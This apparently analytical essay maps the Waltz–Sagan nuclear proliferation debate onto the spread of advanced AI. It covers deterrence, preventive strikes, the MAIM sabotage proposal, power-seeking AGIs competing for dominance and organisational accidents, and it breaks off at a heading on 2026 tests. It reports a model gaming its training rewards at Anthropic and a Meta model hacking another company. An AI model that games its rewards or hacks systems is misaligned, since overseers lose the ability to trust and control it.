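# The Waltz–Sagan nuclear proliferation debate applied to the spread of advanced AI

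## What did Waltz and Sagan disagree about?

The Waltz–Sagan debate is about how the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries affects the risk of war. Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American political scientist, was a leading theorist of "realism", which explains what states do mainly by their need to look after themselves in a world with no government above them. He thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war rarer. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist at Stanford University who studies how organisations handle dangerous technology, thinks each new nuclear state adds serious risks of accident, misjudgement and attack. Scholars call the two positions proliferation optimism and proliferation pessimism. People are returning to the debate because advanced AI is spreading among companies and states, which raises the same question of whether more holders mean more caution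 or more chances for something to go wrong.

Waltz (1981) started the argument with a short paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, which disputed the common belief that every additional nuclear state makes the world more dangerous. Sagan published a long reply in *International Security* in 1994, and a year later he and Waltz set out both cases, with a rejoinder from each, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*. After India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, they added a chapter on South Asia to the second edition, along with passages on terrorism and missile defence. By the third edition, in 2012, they were also arguing about Iraq, North Korea, Iran and the abolition of nuclear weapons. Neither changed his position much, though Waltz's if anything hardened. In 2012, the year before he died, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Iran should get the bomb.

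### Waltz's argument and its conditions

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. Waltz distinguished it from defence, such as a fortress, which dissuades an attacker because the attack will probably fail. Deterrence works even if the attack would succeed, because the victim can punish the attacker afterwards. This requires a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. If an enemy can destroy the weapons on the ground, the threat of retaliation is not credible, and in a crisis both sides have a reason to strike first.

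Waltz's argument starts from the premise that states want to survive. It requires rulers to be averse to catastrophic losses, but not wise or even especially rational. Waltz pointed out that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya both became cautious when punishment from abroad threatened their hold on power. In 1981, they were the favourite examples of rulers who should not be trusted with a nuclear bomb.

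Waltz then claimed that nuclear weapons make it obvious how destructive a war would be. Governments used to blunder into wars because they could imagine winning. Neither Germany nor France tried very hard to avoid war in 1914, since both hoped for victory. In 1941, Japan was counting on a series of events that was possible but not very likely. The result of a nuclear exchange is easy to estimate, even without military training. A country can lose at least as many cities as the number of strategic warheads its enemy can deliver, and a leader who is wondering whether he would lose two cities or ten no longer thinks about what he might gain.

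Waltz thought a very small nuclear force was enough to deter an attack. He did not put the argument in symbols, but it amounts to saying that an attacker who stands to gain G will hold back if p × C > G, where p is the chance of retaliation and C is the harm retaliation would do. Nuclear weapons make C so large that a small p is enough. A new nuclear state might deploy, say, ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its neighbours guess which are real. To disarm it, an attacker would have to know how many warheads there are, where each one is, and that none will move or be fired before the strike lands. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying the rest.

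Waltz therefore concluded that new nuclear states become careful, that wars between them become rare, and that "the measured spread of nuclear weapons is more to be welcomed than feared". He attached several conditions to this claim. He thought "measured" (later "gradual") spread was better than none, and better than rapid spread because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. He found it reassuring that only seven states had acquired nuclear weapons in thirty-five years, and he did not want the United States to give them to other countries to promote peace. He also required that a state's nuclear forces be able to survive an attack, not depend on firing at the first alarm, and not be set off by accident or by an officer acting without authorization, and he held that deterrence protects only what is clearly a country's own.

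Waltz was talking about general war. He allowed that a small state might use its weapons, but judged that if it did, "the world will not end". That is probably right, but it is a large concession, and the people who could be attacked might want a say in whether to accept the risk.

### Where Sagan expects organisations to fail

In *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of the book, Sagan tested Waltz's argument against three requirements for stable deterrence: no state attacks a rival preventively while the rival is arming, both sides have forces that survive a first strike, and no weapon goes off by accident or without authority. Waltz had discussed all three in 1981, so the two disagreed less than their titles suggest. They agreed on what stable deterrence needs, but Waltz expected states to provide it because doing so is plainly in their interest. Sagan disputed that states make this calculation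 at all. Military organisations build, guard and operate the weapons, and he doubted that they reliably do what the national interest requires.

Sagan argued that large organisations have limited powers of calculation, so they rely on routines, settle for the first acceptable option and look for trouble where they last found it. He also saw them as coalitions of units whose desire for budgets, careers and independence can override the organisation's goals. He deliberately took most of his evidence from the United States. Its armed forces are highly professional and under civilian control, so if these problems occurred there, he expected them to be worse elsewhere.

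A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Sagan thinks military officers find the idea more attractive than civilians do because they tend to think war is inevitable, learn to define victory in military terms, like to hold the initiative, and do not have to govern the defeated country afterwards. He documents this thinking in Washington in 1953 and 1954. General Nathan Twining of the Air Force warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the United States was drifting towards a point at which its survival would depend on Soviet goodwill. Admiral Arthur Radford then told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a successful nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had "atomic plenty". President Eisenhower rejected preventive war, asking a group of officers what they would do with such a victory.

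Waltz thought there was no good time for any country to launch a preventive strike. Unless the attacker destroys the target's entire nuclear potential, it must strike repeatedly or occupy the country. He thought Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor only made Arab governments more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it. Once the target might have even one or two crude weapons, the attacker risks nuclear retaliation against its own cities.

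The 1950s provide only limited evidence for either side because they fit both accounts. American officers favored preventive war, as Sagan would expect, but the government rejected it, as Waltz would expect. Sagan worries about countries where no civilian leader can overrule the generals, as Eisenhower could. He cites Pakistan, whose military-led government attacked India in 1965 before an expected Indian build-up. Later events have gone against Waltz's expectation that preventive strikes would be rare. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But these were conventional raids on countries without a bomb, the stage at which Waltz thought a strike looked most promising. Elected civilians ordered the raids, which does not fit Sagan's explanation very well either.

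Sagan gives three reasons why a military would build forces that an enemy can destroy: shelters and decoys take money that would otherwise buy missiles, established services dislike new ways of basing weapons, and routines reveal where weapons are hidden. Soviet missile submarines were vulnerable even though most people consider such submarines the hardest part of an arsenal to find. In the early 1970s, their patrol orders in the Pacific ran through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk. The Soviet navy thought those waters were safe and left many messages unencrypted. A sign on the beach prohibited fishermen from anchoring near the cable. The crew of the USS *Halibut* found and tapped the cable, and American attack submarines could then trail the Soviet boats. The Soviet command kept using it until a spy told Moscow about the tap.

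Waltz would reply that an American president still could not have been sure of destroying every submarine, bomber and missile. China is a harder test of his argument because it had far fewer weapons to hide. It exploded its first bomb in 1964 and, by Sagan's account, had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s. Such a long period of vulnerability is much as Sagan's theory predicts, but nobody attacked China during it. The Soviet military did prepare for a possible strike in 1969, and the Politburo declined to approve it, in part, Sagan writes, because the United States put its own nuclear forces on alert. If Sagan is right, China's deterrent worked with help from a rival superpower, which is not quite the kind of deterrence Waltz described.

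### Accidents

Sagan's argument about the danger of accidents drew on normal accident theory, which is named after the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow claimed that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily follow. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other so quickly, and in so fixed an order, that there is no slack for catching mistakes. A large arsenal that must be able to retaliate within minutes has both properties.

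High-reliability theory is the rival claim that well-designed organisations can run hazardous systems with very few serious failures by using backups, learning from their errors, and drilling their people in a culture of safety. Sagan thinks all of these can backfire. Backups make a system harder to understand, operators stop reporting errors because leaders blame them, and a proud organisation covers up its failures. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher command.

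His most instructive case is the radar station at Thule in Greenland. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, feared that if it lost contact with the station, it would not know whether a line had failed or a Soviet attack had begun. Sensors on the base could already signal a nuclear explosion, but the command wanted its own check, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead with thermonuclear bombs on board. Nobody at headquarters had imagined that the plane might crash and a bomb go off. The radar would then have stopped transmitting and the sensors would have signaled a nuclear explosion, so the safeguard would have produced convincing evidence of an attack that never happened. A B-52 on this duty did crash near the base in January 1968. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off on the sea ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

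Waltz argued that new nuclear states will look after their weapons because they do not want retaliation for a mistake, and that the older powers all managed to control crude early arsenals during their most hostile years. He also argued that a dozen bombs are much simpler to supervise than the Strategic Air Command was, so Sagan should not assume that newer nuclear states will have worse troubles than the United States did. Sagan partly agrees. He would like the United States and Russia to copy some of the newer nuclear states by keeping few weapons, stored in pieces away from their missiles and under civilian control. But he doubts that a poor state with an enemy on its border and only minutes of warning will keep its weapons that way in a crisis.

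A 1960 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine offered another defence of the optimists' position: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." On this view, deterrence works on a frightened commander facing a false alarm as well as on a calm planner, because both must still decide to fire. But deterrence helps only if the commander has time to decide, and tight coupling takes that time away.

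Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, notes that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, despite a number of close calls. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, questions whether the past is a reliable guide to rare catastrophes. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 per cent a year, the chance of eighty years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. With a tenth of that annual risk, it would be about 92 per cent. Eighty years without an accident therefore favour the lower risk over the higher one by only about two to one. The blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), on Arms Control Wonk, calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz every time. This is somewhat unfair to Waltz, who never promised that no bomb would go off.

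### How the dispute has fared

Waltz's main condition was that nuclear weapons spread slowly, and so far they have. President Kennedy speculated in 1963 that fifteen to twenty countries might be able to deploy them by 1975, but Waltz counted only nine in *Waltz Responds*, part of a 2010 exchange with Sagan. He thought the spread had been slow because most countries feel safe enough without the bomb, and he gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty no credit. Since rapid spread has never happened, the historical evidence covers only the slow spread that Waltz was prepared to defend. In *Sagan Responds*, from the same exchange, Sagan accused him of exaggerating how much peace the weapons bring.

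Two statistical studies tried to measure that effect, with very different results. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states in each year from the late nineteenth century to 2000, according to whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons. War was far less likely when both had them, but disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller did not believe the estimate from earlier work of this kind that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war.

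They were right to be suspicious. A logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes such as war, estimates a coefficient b, which multiplies the odds by e to the power b. A 2.7-million-fold drop means b is about −14.8. Coefficients that large typically appear when a category contains no wars at all. The best-fitting coefficient is then minus infinity, and the software reports the value at which it stopped. With methods better suited to such data, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the risk of war for pairs in which both states had the bomb, and none in lower-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level disputes but not more wars, apparently because states widen their interests once they have the bomb.

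This result hurts Waltz more than it helps Sagan. A real but modest effect would also show up as "no significant difference" in so little data, since nine nuclear states make only thirty-six pairs, most of which have nothing to fight about. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both held nuclear tests, Pakistani troops seized heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir, near Kargil. The fighting killed roughly a thousand people, which is the threshold for a war in such datasets. Depending on whether Kargil is counted, nuclear pairs have fought one war or none.

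Matthew Kroenig's *The History of Proliferation Optimism* (2015) challenges the optimists' logic. If nuclear war were as unthinkable as they say, nuclear threats would not frighten anyone, so deterrence works only where the danger is real. A sane leader will not choose nuclear war, but may sensibly raise the risk of one and wait for the other side to give way. Marc Trachtenberg had made a related case in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the second edition in The National Interest. He argued that where arsenals cancel out, the side more willing to risk war wins disputes, and governments learn that recklessness works. He also thought Sagan had conceded too much, since Sagan's objections would disappear if every state managed its weapons properly.

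Waltz argued in the 1981 paper that the defender of a homeland cares more than the attacker, and that both sides know it. That argument works for Moscow or Washington but not for Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. Waltz had acknowledged this limit in general terms, writing that where territory is disputed "deterrent writs do not run". Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* applied his argument to India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests. The fighting at Kargil supported Sagan's case because both states had nuclear weapons, but it also supported Waltz's because it stayed small.

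On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, flew more than a hundred kilometres past the border, and hurt nobody. The Indian government took two days to acknowledge the launch, first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. The accident is a strong example for Sagan. Waltz's side can point out that Pakistan did not fire back, as they would expect of a government with a great deal to lose.

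The fighting of May 2025 was a more serious test. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May. India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one at Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. Optimists can point out that two bitter enemies stopped within a week, with no invasion and no nuclear use. Pessimists can reply that nuclear states bombed each other's heartlands, well outside the disputed territory that Waltz had set aside, and question how many more times they can do so without a nuclear war. The stray missile of 2022 landed in a quiet month, so its harmless end is weak evidence of how Pakistani commanders would have interpreted the same radar track during those four days.

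## Would more holders of advanced AI keep one another in check?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made the best-known recent case for putting advanced AI into as many hands as possible. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026 about superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything), he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could gain an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he thinks a lone owner of superhuman hacking skill could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, people would use it to repair their own systems. He considers it most dangerous for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

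Zuckerberg doesn't mention Waltz or Sagan, but like Waltz, he trusts competing interests more than good intentions. Waltz, however, wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly among states, while Zuckerberg wants billions of people to use AI. Most of those users would not be holders, because they would use a model that Meta runs and controls. Only models whose weights Meta publishes would add holders. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day the essay came out, Meta announced both an open model that runs on a personal computer and separate access for developers to a more powerful one.

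Zuckerberg does not want power to be very balanced either. He wants the police and the armed forces to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He wants developers to give the American government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early, and he supports the export controls on chips that slow foreign developers. These aims are sensible, but they make safety depend on the right people being ahead.

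He is less confident about biology, where he asks for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change the strategy if harmful examples emerged, though if the first example were an engineered epidemic, it could do great harm.

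David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute answered Zuckerberg in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He points out that Cold War strategists spent careers looking for a stable arrangement between two main players, while Zuckerberg is proposing 8.3 billion. Even if a stable arrangement exists, the world might have to go through cyber "carnage" to reach it. Wroe also rejects the choice between open access and monopoly, since elected governments can regulate AI without handing it to one or two companies. He exaggerates in saying that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats, because Zuckerberg's essay asks for caution about them but keeps the general strategy. But he is right that the caution is awkward for Zuckerberg, because people can quickly repair a known flaw in software but not in human bodies. Wroe doesn't cite Sagan either, though his worry about the transition is close to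 Sagan's worry about new nuclear states.

Other critics complained that a balance of power among people helps little if people don't control the machines. The newsletter Platformer accused Zuckerberg of turning AI safety into a question of who holds power. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked in Fortune why Meta thought anyone could control such systems when its own model had hacked another company. Zuckerberg concedes part of the problem, which is that an AI able to improve itself might get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He hopes that several developers will reach that point at about the same time, and that most computing power will keep serving ordinary people's goals.

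### Several AGIs or one

Another argument for many systems over one doesn't assume that people stay in charge. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They suppose that AGIs will plan strategically and seek power, and that each new one has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share human values, and people may be able to join coalitions, as small states do. They accept that the AGIs might fight endlessly, with humans as civilian casualties, but they tentatively prefer many to one.

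The example depends on the AGIs turning out well or badly independently of one another. If each of twenty independent AGIs has a ten per cent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But developers copy each other's methods and train on much the same data, so a flaw in one system is likely to turn up in the others. If all twenty succeed or fail together, the chance of getting a friendly one is only ten per cent. Even if one of the twenty is friendly, it may not provide much protection against the others.

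Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether several AGIs would coexist for long. In their simplest model, the first AGI attacks its rival as soon as it can. The first needs time A to prepare the attack, and the second, which starts later by a lag L, needs time D to prepare a defence. The first wins outright if A < L + D, so a defender who works as fast as the attacker still loses because it started later. In their worked example, someone who expects L to be months and A and D to be days might put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that a world of many AGIs could be both safer and hard to reach.

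### Balance and deterrence

In that model an attack either succeeds completely or fails, and nobody retaliates. The same is true of Zuckerberg's lawyers and hackers, who protect people through balance and defence, by matching an opponent's strength or keeping him out, rather than through deterrence.

The political scientist James Fearon explains why the difference matters in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on how its army and economy compared with its enemy's. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 per cent of China's, so under those conditions it would have needed a powerful ally. With nuclear weapons, it can deter an invasion by far stronger countries. Fearon compares the older kind of conflict to a wrestling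 match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares the nuclear kind to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

Waltz wrote a good deal about the balance of power, but his case for spreading nuclear weapons depends on the threat of retaliation. A rough balance didn't prevent war in 1914, so wide possession of AI could stop anyone from dominating and still leave war attractive. To borrow Waltz's argument, an advocate of spreading AI would have to show that a would-be holder can survive long enough to acquire the capability, and can then retaliate with it after an attack. These are the first two of Sagan's three requirements for stable deterrence.

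### Would a lagging state attack first?

Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks a preventive attack is the path to war most closely tied to an AGI race. A state that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might hit data centres, chip factories or power lines, corrupt the models, or target the researchers. The decision would depend on what its leaders believed, largely regardless of whether AGI really brought such an advantage. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that attacked out of strategic desperation. A state that had already built AGI might also attack to keep its lead.

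A lagging state has good reasons to wait, however. China might do better by letting American companies work out how to build advanced AI, stealing what they learn, and then putting AI to use faster. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds that many influential people in China doubt that current language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). If they go on doubting it, they'll have no reason to risk a war. If they change their minds late, they may have little time to decide whether to risk one.

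Waltz's objection that a single raid rarely finishes a programme applies to AI too, since a country can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. But AI favours the attacker more than the bomb does, because a country becomes dangerous to attack once it has a crude warhead, and an AI programme has no equally clear threshold. Rivals could therefore be tempted to attack for years.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and the first-named author of the collection, concludes that the world should get through this period quickly. She builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. She worries about a long period when nobody knows how far along anyone else is, and thinks fast development that rivals can observe would be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote the next chapter, would side with Waltz in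 preferring a slow pace. He thinks haste already makes companies cut corners, and competition gives them strong reason to hide their progress. Kreps's plan needs a race that is both fast and open, which would be hard to achieve when each rival hopes to win.

### Could AI strike back?

To keep a second-strike capability, a state would have to protect the hardware that runs its AI as well as the model itself. The model seems easy to protect, because it is a file and a copy can be stored in a vault. But running it takes thousands of working chips with power and cooling, and an attacker would target those. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, estimates that building a leading data centre deep underground would cost several hundred billion dollars and take three to five times as long as usual.

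A state could prepare its retaliation in advance, for example by hiding malicious code in its enemy's electricity grid, but it would struggle to make the threat believable. The enemy will remove the code if the state reveals it, but has nothing specific to fear otherwise. Even the owner can't be sure that the code still works. Nor can anyone predict the damage, whereas Waltz thought even a layman could work out what warheads would do to cities. Drones or missiles designed by AI would be easier to count, but then the survivable weapon is the drone or missile, and AI has only made it better.

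The threat of hitting the attacker's AI in return may not deter an attack either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own programme to destroy a better one, as a chess player trades a rook for a queen. Waltz could assume that the harm of nuclear retaliation would far exceed any gain from attacking. With AI, the gain may be enormous, since it could include escaping permanent domination, and both the likelihood and the harm of retaliation are uncertain.

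Fearon sees one way in which AI could make states more cautious. If both sides are good at breaking into military computers, neither can be sure that its own weapons will work, so both have a reason not to start a war. He calls this "a mild force for peace", and only if the two sides are about equally good. This reverses Waltz's reasoning, since leaders would be careful because they couldn't foresee the result of a war. But leaders in that position have often persuaded themselves that things would go well.

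### Nuclear weapons may do the deterring

Rivals that already have nuclear weapons may not need an AI equivalent of a second strike to deter one another. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. As long as nuclear deterrence holds, they argue, even a large lead in AI will not let one nuclear power dictate to another on matters such as its territory or the survival of its government. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet there are still limits to what the United States can make Russia do. They draw their theory from Jervis and Thomas Schelling, another classic nuclear strategist, but their conclusion is similar to Waltz's.

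They see three ways AI might end this protection. It could find all of a rival's weapons so that a surprise attack destroys them together, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or improve missile defence enough to stop whatever is left. Finding submarines is probably the hardest part. A state might use AI to combine sonar, readings of magnetic disturbances and satellite images of faint wakes. But the search covers tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The other side can also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Missing one submarine would ruin the plan, because it may carry as many as 200 warheads.

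Fearon reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody could test such an attack beforehand. Thousands of things would have to go right the first time, and an AI would have no real data from which to estimate the odds. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't guarantee safety, because a nuclear state could try to smuggle in small bombs, just as smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries. Fearon, too, draws on Schelling rather than on Waltz or Sagan. His argument is strong if the leader considering an attack needs to be nearly certain it will work. It's weaker if that leader thinks he is about to lose everything anyway, and weaker still if AI progresses too fast for the other side to adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that temporary windows of vulnerability could open, as they did when the United States could track Soviet submarines.

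Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect a government that merely fears its arsenal is becoming vulnerable to take dangerous precautions. It might let more people order a launch, in case drones kill the president, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. A weak state might even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and bring on a nuclear winter. Each of these would preserve the threat of retaliation that Waltz relied on, but would also raise the risk of the accidental or unauthorised launch that worried Sagan. Goldstein and Salib don't name either of them, but their examples illustrate why both had a point.

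If nuclear weapons are what keep the AI leaders in check, only the nine countries that have them can deter the leaders this way, and only when the stakes are high enough. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win proxy wars that no rival would risk a nuclear exchange to prevent. Waltz's logic would then give little support to spreading AI, because a tenth or twentieth holder of advanced AI without nuclear weapons would add nothing to this kind of deterrence.

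### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the most developed attempt to build a deterrence regime around AI itself. Its proponents are Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the system and endangers everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to spy on the project. If the rivals don't like what they find, they can bribe insiders or quietly spoil the training so that the finished model performs poorly. They can then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects this response should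 decide not to race.

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) is meant to recall mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But Waltz's deterrence begins once a state has the weapon, while MAIM is supposed to stop a state from getting it. A later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Preventive attack, the first item on Sagan's list of ways deterrence can fail, is how MAIM would be enforced. The nuclear stalemate also leaves cities exposed and weapons safe, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to stay exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree to build their data centres far from cities and not to fortify them.

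Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation for everyone outside the great powers. They would track advanced chips as governments track enriched uranium, guard the weights of the most capable models, and keep dangerous abilities away from "rogue actors", which include small pariah states as well as terrorists, who may be impossible to deter. Waltz thought that even Idi Amin and Gaddafi could be deterred, so he would have objected to including the pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues invoke neither Waltz nor Sagan, and assigning their proposal to either one would be misleading, because they trust a few great powers to restrain each other, as an optimist would, but treat further spread as a danger.

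Critics have questioned whether rivals could observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than they expected. A government might miss such a breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. If each side knows that the other might make this mistake, both have a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. That is a fair point, but governments would have to agree to the inspections first. Until then, under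 MAIM they would be preparing attacks using information that both sides of this argument consider poor.

It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at AI research that runs on its own, with a huge number of AIs building the next generation. They add that vague threats can work. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

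Zuckerberg's essay shows how hard even that red line would be to apply. He argues that developers will fall behind unless they give their AI a substantial share of computing power to improve itself. He wants Meta and others to allow some self-improvement while reserving the "significant majority" of computing power for people's own goals. A foreign government would have to decide whether the minority share of some of the world's largest computing fleets was being used to develop a commercial product or to seek dominance.

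Escalation is the most serious difficulty, because fear of retaliation may deter states from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show that they are serious and leave time to negotiate. They also expect attitudes to change once governments see a bid for superintelligence as an act of aggression. This could happen, but the country whose data centres are being sabotaged would also have to see its own bid as aggression.

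Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND made a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that defies a threat of sabotage risks losing only the AI programme it would lose by giving in, so it has little reason to give in. If racing costs K, winning is worth G and sabotage works with probability s, then racing is worthwhile when (1 − s) × G > K. If winning is worth a hundred times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 99 per cent of the time to make racing not worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the racer down, make it spend money on protection, and push it towards less dangerous methods. These effects would be useful, but they would mostly just delay the racer. To make a defiant state lose more than its programme, a rival would have to threaten a wider war, and between nuclear powers that again means relying on nuclear weapons.

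Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that it would then set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The probability of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. Delaney bases these figures on his personal judgement and treats each country as a single decision-maker. He thinks this is roughly true of China but admits that it fits the United States less well, because private companies make many of the important choices there. Sagan would doubt it in both cases, since the people who plan the sabotage and the people who run the data centres would have their own interests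 and routines.

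## Can the organisations that hold advanced AI avoid serious accidents?

Sagan's third requirement for stable deterrence was that no weapon goes off by accident or without authorisation. The nearest equivalent for AI is that no model does serious harm its holder didn't order. This requirement matters even if AI deters nobody, because an accident can still hurt outsiders.

Perrow's theory is about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. AI development is complex because developers train models partly on practice tasks that reward success, and they often can't predict what else a model will learn from them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the trouble this caused at one leading company. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and found problems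 in more than 10 per cent of its training environments, the settings in which models practise. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use.

Training isn't tightly coupled, though. It takes weeks or months, and a company can stop it, return to an earlier copy or decide not to release the result. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training because the model had started to game its rewards. The coupling is tighter when a model works by itself, because it can take hundreds of steps before a person looks at any of them. A flaw introduced in training may only appear at that point.

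### Accidents that begin with the designers

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) starts from Sagan's work on nuclear accidents but departs from it. Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both concentrate on what armed forces do with equipment they already have. Ding argues that by then the designers and contractors have made most of the choices that matter. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps, according to which 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage.

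In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding says this wasn't a normal accident, since people understood the cause. Sagan could answer that large organisations often ignore what their own users do, but Ding's explanation is more useful for preventing future accidents.

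Ding blames the fixed sequence armed forces follow when they buy software, which lets users try it only when it is too late to change much. He argues that this problem contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries firing on friendly forces in 2003, and the 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors and which the Navy at first blamed on the crew. He contrasts these cases with the 2021 Kabul airlift, where the developers of one program kept revising it with its users.

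This lesson applies fairly directly to governments that buy AI from companies. It's less useful to the companies, which already revise their models constantly. Anthropic had to freeze its training tasks because it had been making revisions faster than it could check them.

### The tests of 2026

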